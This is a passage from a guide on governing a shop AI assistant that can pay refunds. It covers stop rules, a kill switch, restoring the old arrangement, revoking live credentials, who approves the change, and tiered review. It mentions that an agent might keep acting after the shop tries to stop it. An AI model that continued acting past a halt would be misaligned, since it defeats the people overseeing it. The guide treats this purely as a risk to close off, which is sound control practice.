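The team should agree on its reasons for stopping before staff get used to the new arrangement. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains how to get these from a hazard analysis. Inverting a hazard gives a rule, such as "the assistant must not pay refunds outside an open case". An if-then statement then says what happens if the rule fails. The shop's might be:

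- If the assistant pays a refund outside an open case, stop all its payments immediately.
- If two of the refunds that staff check in a week are wrong, stop its payments until someone finds the cause.
- If refunds reach the cap two days running and nobody can explain why, reduce the cap to €200.
- If the log or the running total stops working, stop its payments until it is repaired.

Any staff member should be able to stop the payments, but only the person who approved the right should be able to restore it.

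The *Agentic AI addendum introduction* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency calls for ways to halt agents quickly and restore the last known safe state. For the shop, that state is the old arrangement, where the assistant proposes refunds and staff accept them. Staff should keep using it for larger refunds so that they can easily return to it for all refunds.

An agent may be able to keep acting after the shop tries to stop it. AWS recommends credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes, so if the shop only stops issuing new ones, an existing credential could work for up to another hour, which may be long enough to spend the rest of the cap. The shop therefore also has to cancel live credentials and queued refunds. Microsoft recommends practising this in advance, along with recovery from common failures. The shop can't undo a refund that has already reached a customer's card, so it also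 needs a plan for contacting the customer.

### Who decides

The head of customer service asked for the new right and will benefit from it, so someone else should approve it. This could be the finance manager, since she would have to explain any loss. Microsoft recommends a named owner for both approvals and incident response. IMDA adds that organisations should define responsibilities with outside vendors. For the shop, this would include deciding who calls whom if the payment provider sees an unusual run of refunds on a Sunday.

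The finance manager should sign a short record that lists the model version, the tools, the limits, the test results and the remaining risk. "I accept a possible loss of €4,000 over two days" is more useful than "the risk is low", because she can compare the figure with what the shop would gain. She should also know that losses that build up slowly could exceed it.

### Shorter checks for smaller changes

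Staff may object that this would slow down useful work, and the objection would be reasonable if the shop required nine steps every time somebody changed a setting. Surapani and colleagues warn that developers bypass official procedures when the alternative is easier, and a tool connected in secret gets no review.

The shop can match the review to the change:

| Review | When to use it | What it involves |
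|---|---|---|
| Short check, about ten minutes | Small changes that staff can easily undo, such as a new product category | One colleague confirms that the change adds no data source, destination or action, and breaks no claim |
| Standard review, about a day | New access to private data, or new actions that staff can undo | The claims, the map, the limits and the affected tests |
| Full review, several days | Payments, messages to outsiders, deletions or changes to permissions | All nine steps |

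If the colleague doing a short check is unsure of an answer, the change should get a standard review. IMDA warns that small changes can have outsized effects, especially in complex systems, so a change shouldn't qualify for a short check just because its description is short.

A full review may still be worth the time. Suppose the refund review takes 24 hours of work and the new right saves staff two minutes on each of 30 refunds a day. Staff would save an hour a day and recover the review time in 24 working days. If the right saved only ten minutes a day, recovering it would take 144 working days, and the shop would probably do better with the twice-daily list.

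People can also avoid a full review by splitting a large change into small ones. If someone raises the €50 refund limit by 10% six times, each increase looks minor, but the limit ends up at almost €89. The colleague doing a short check should therefore compare the proposed limit with the one in the last full review, not with the current one.
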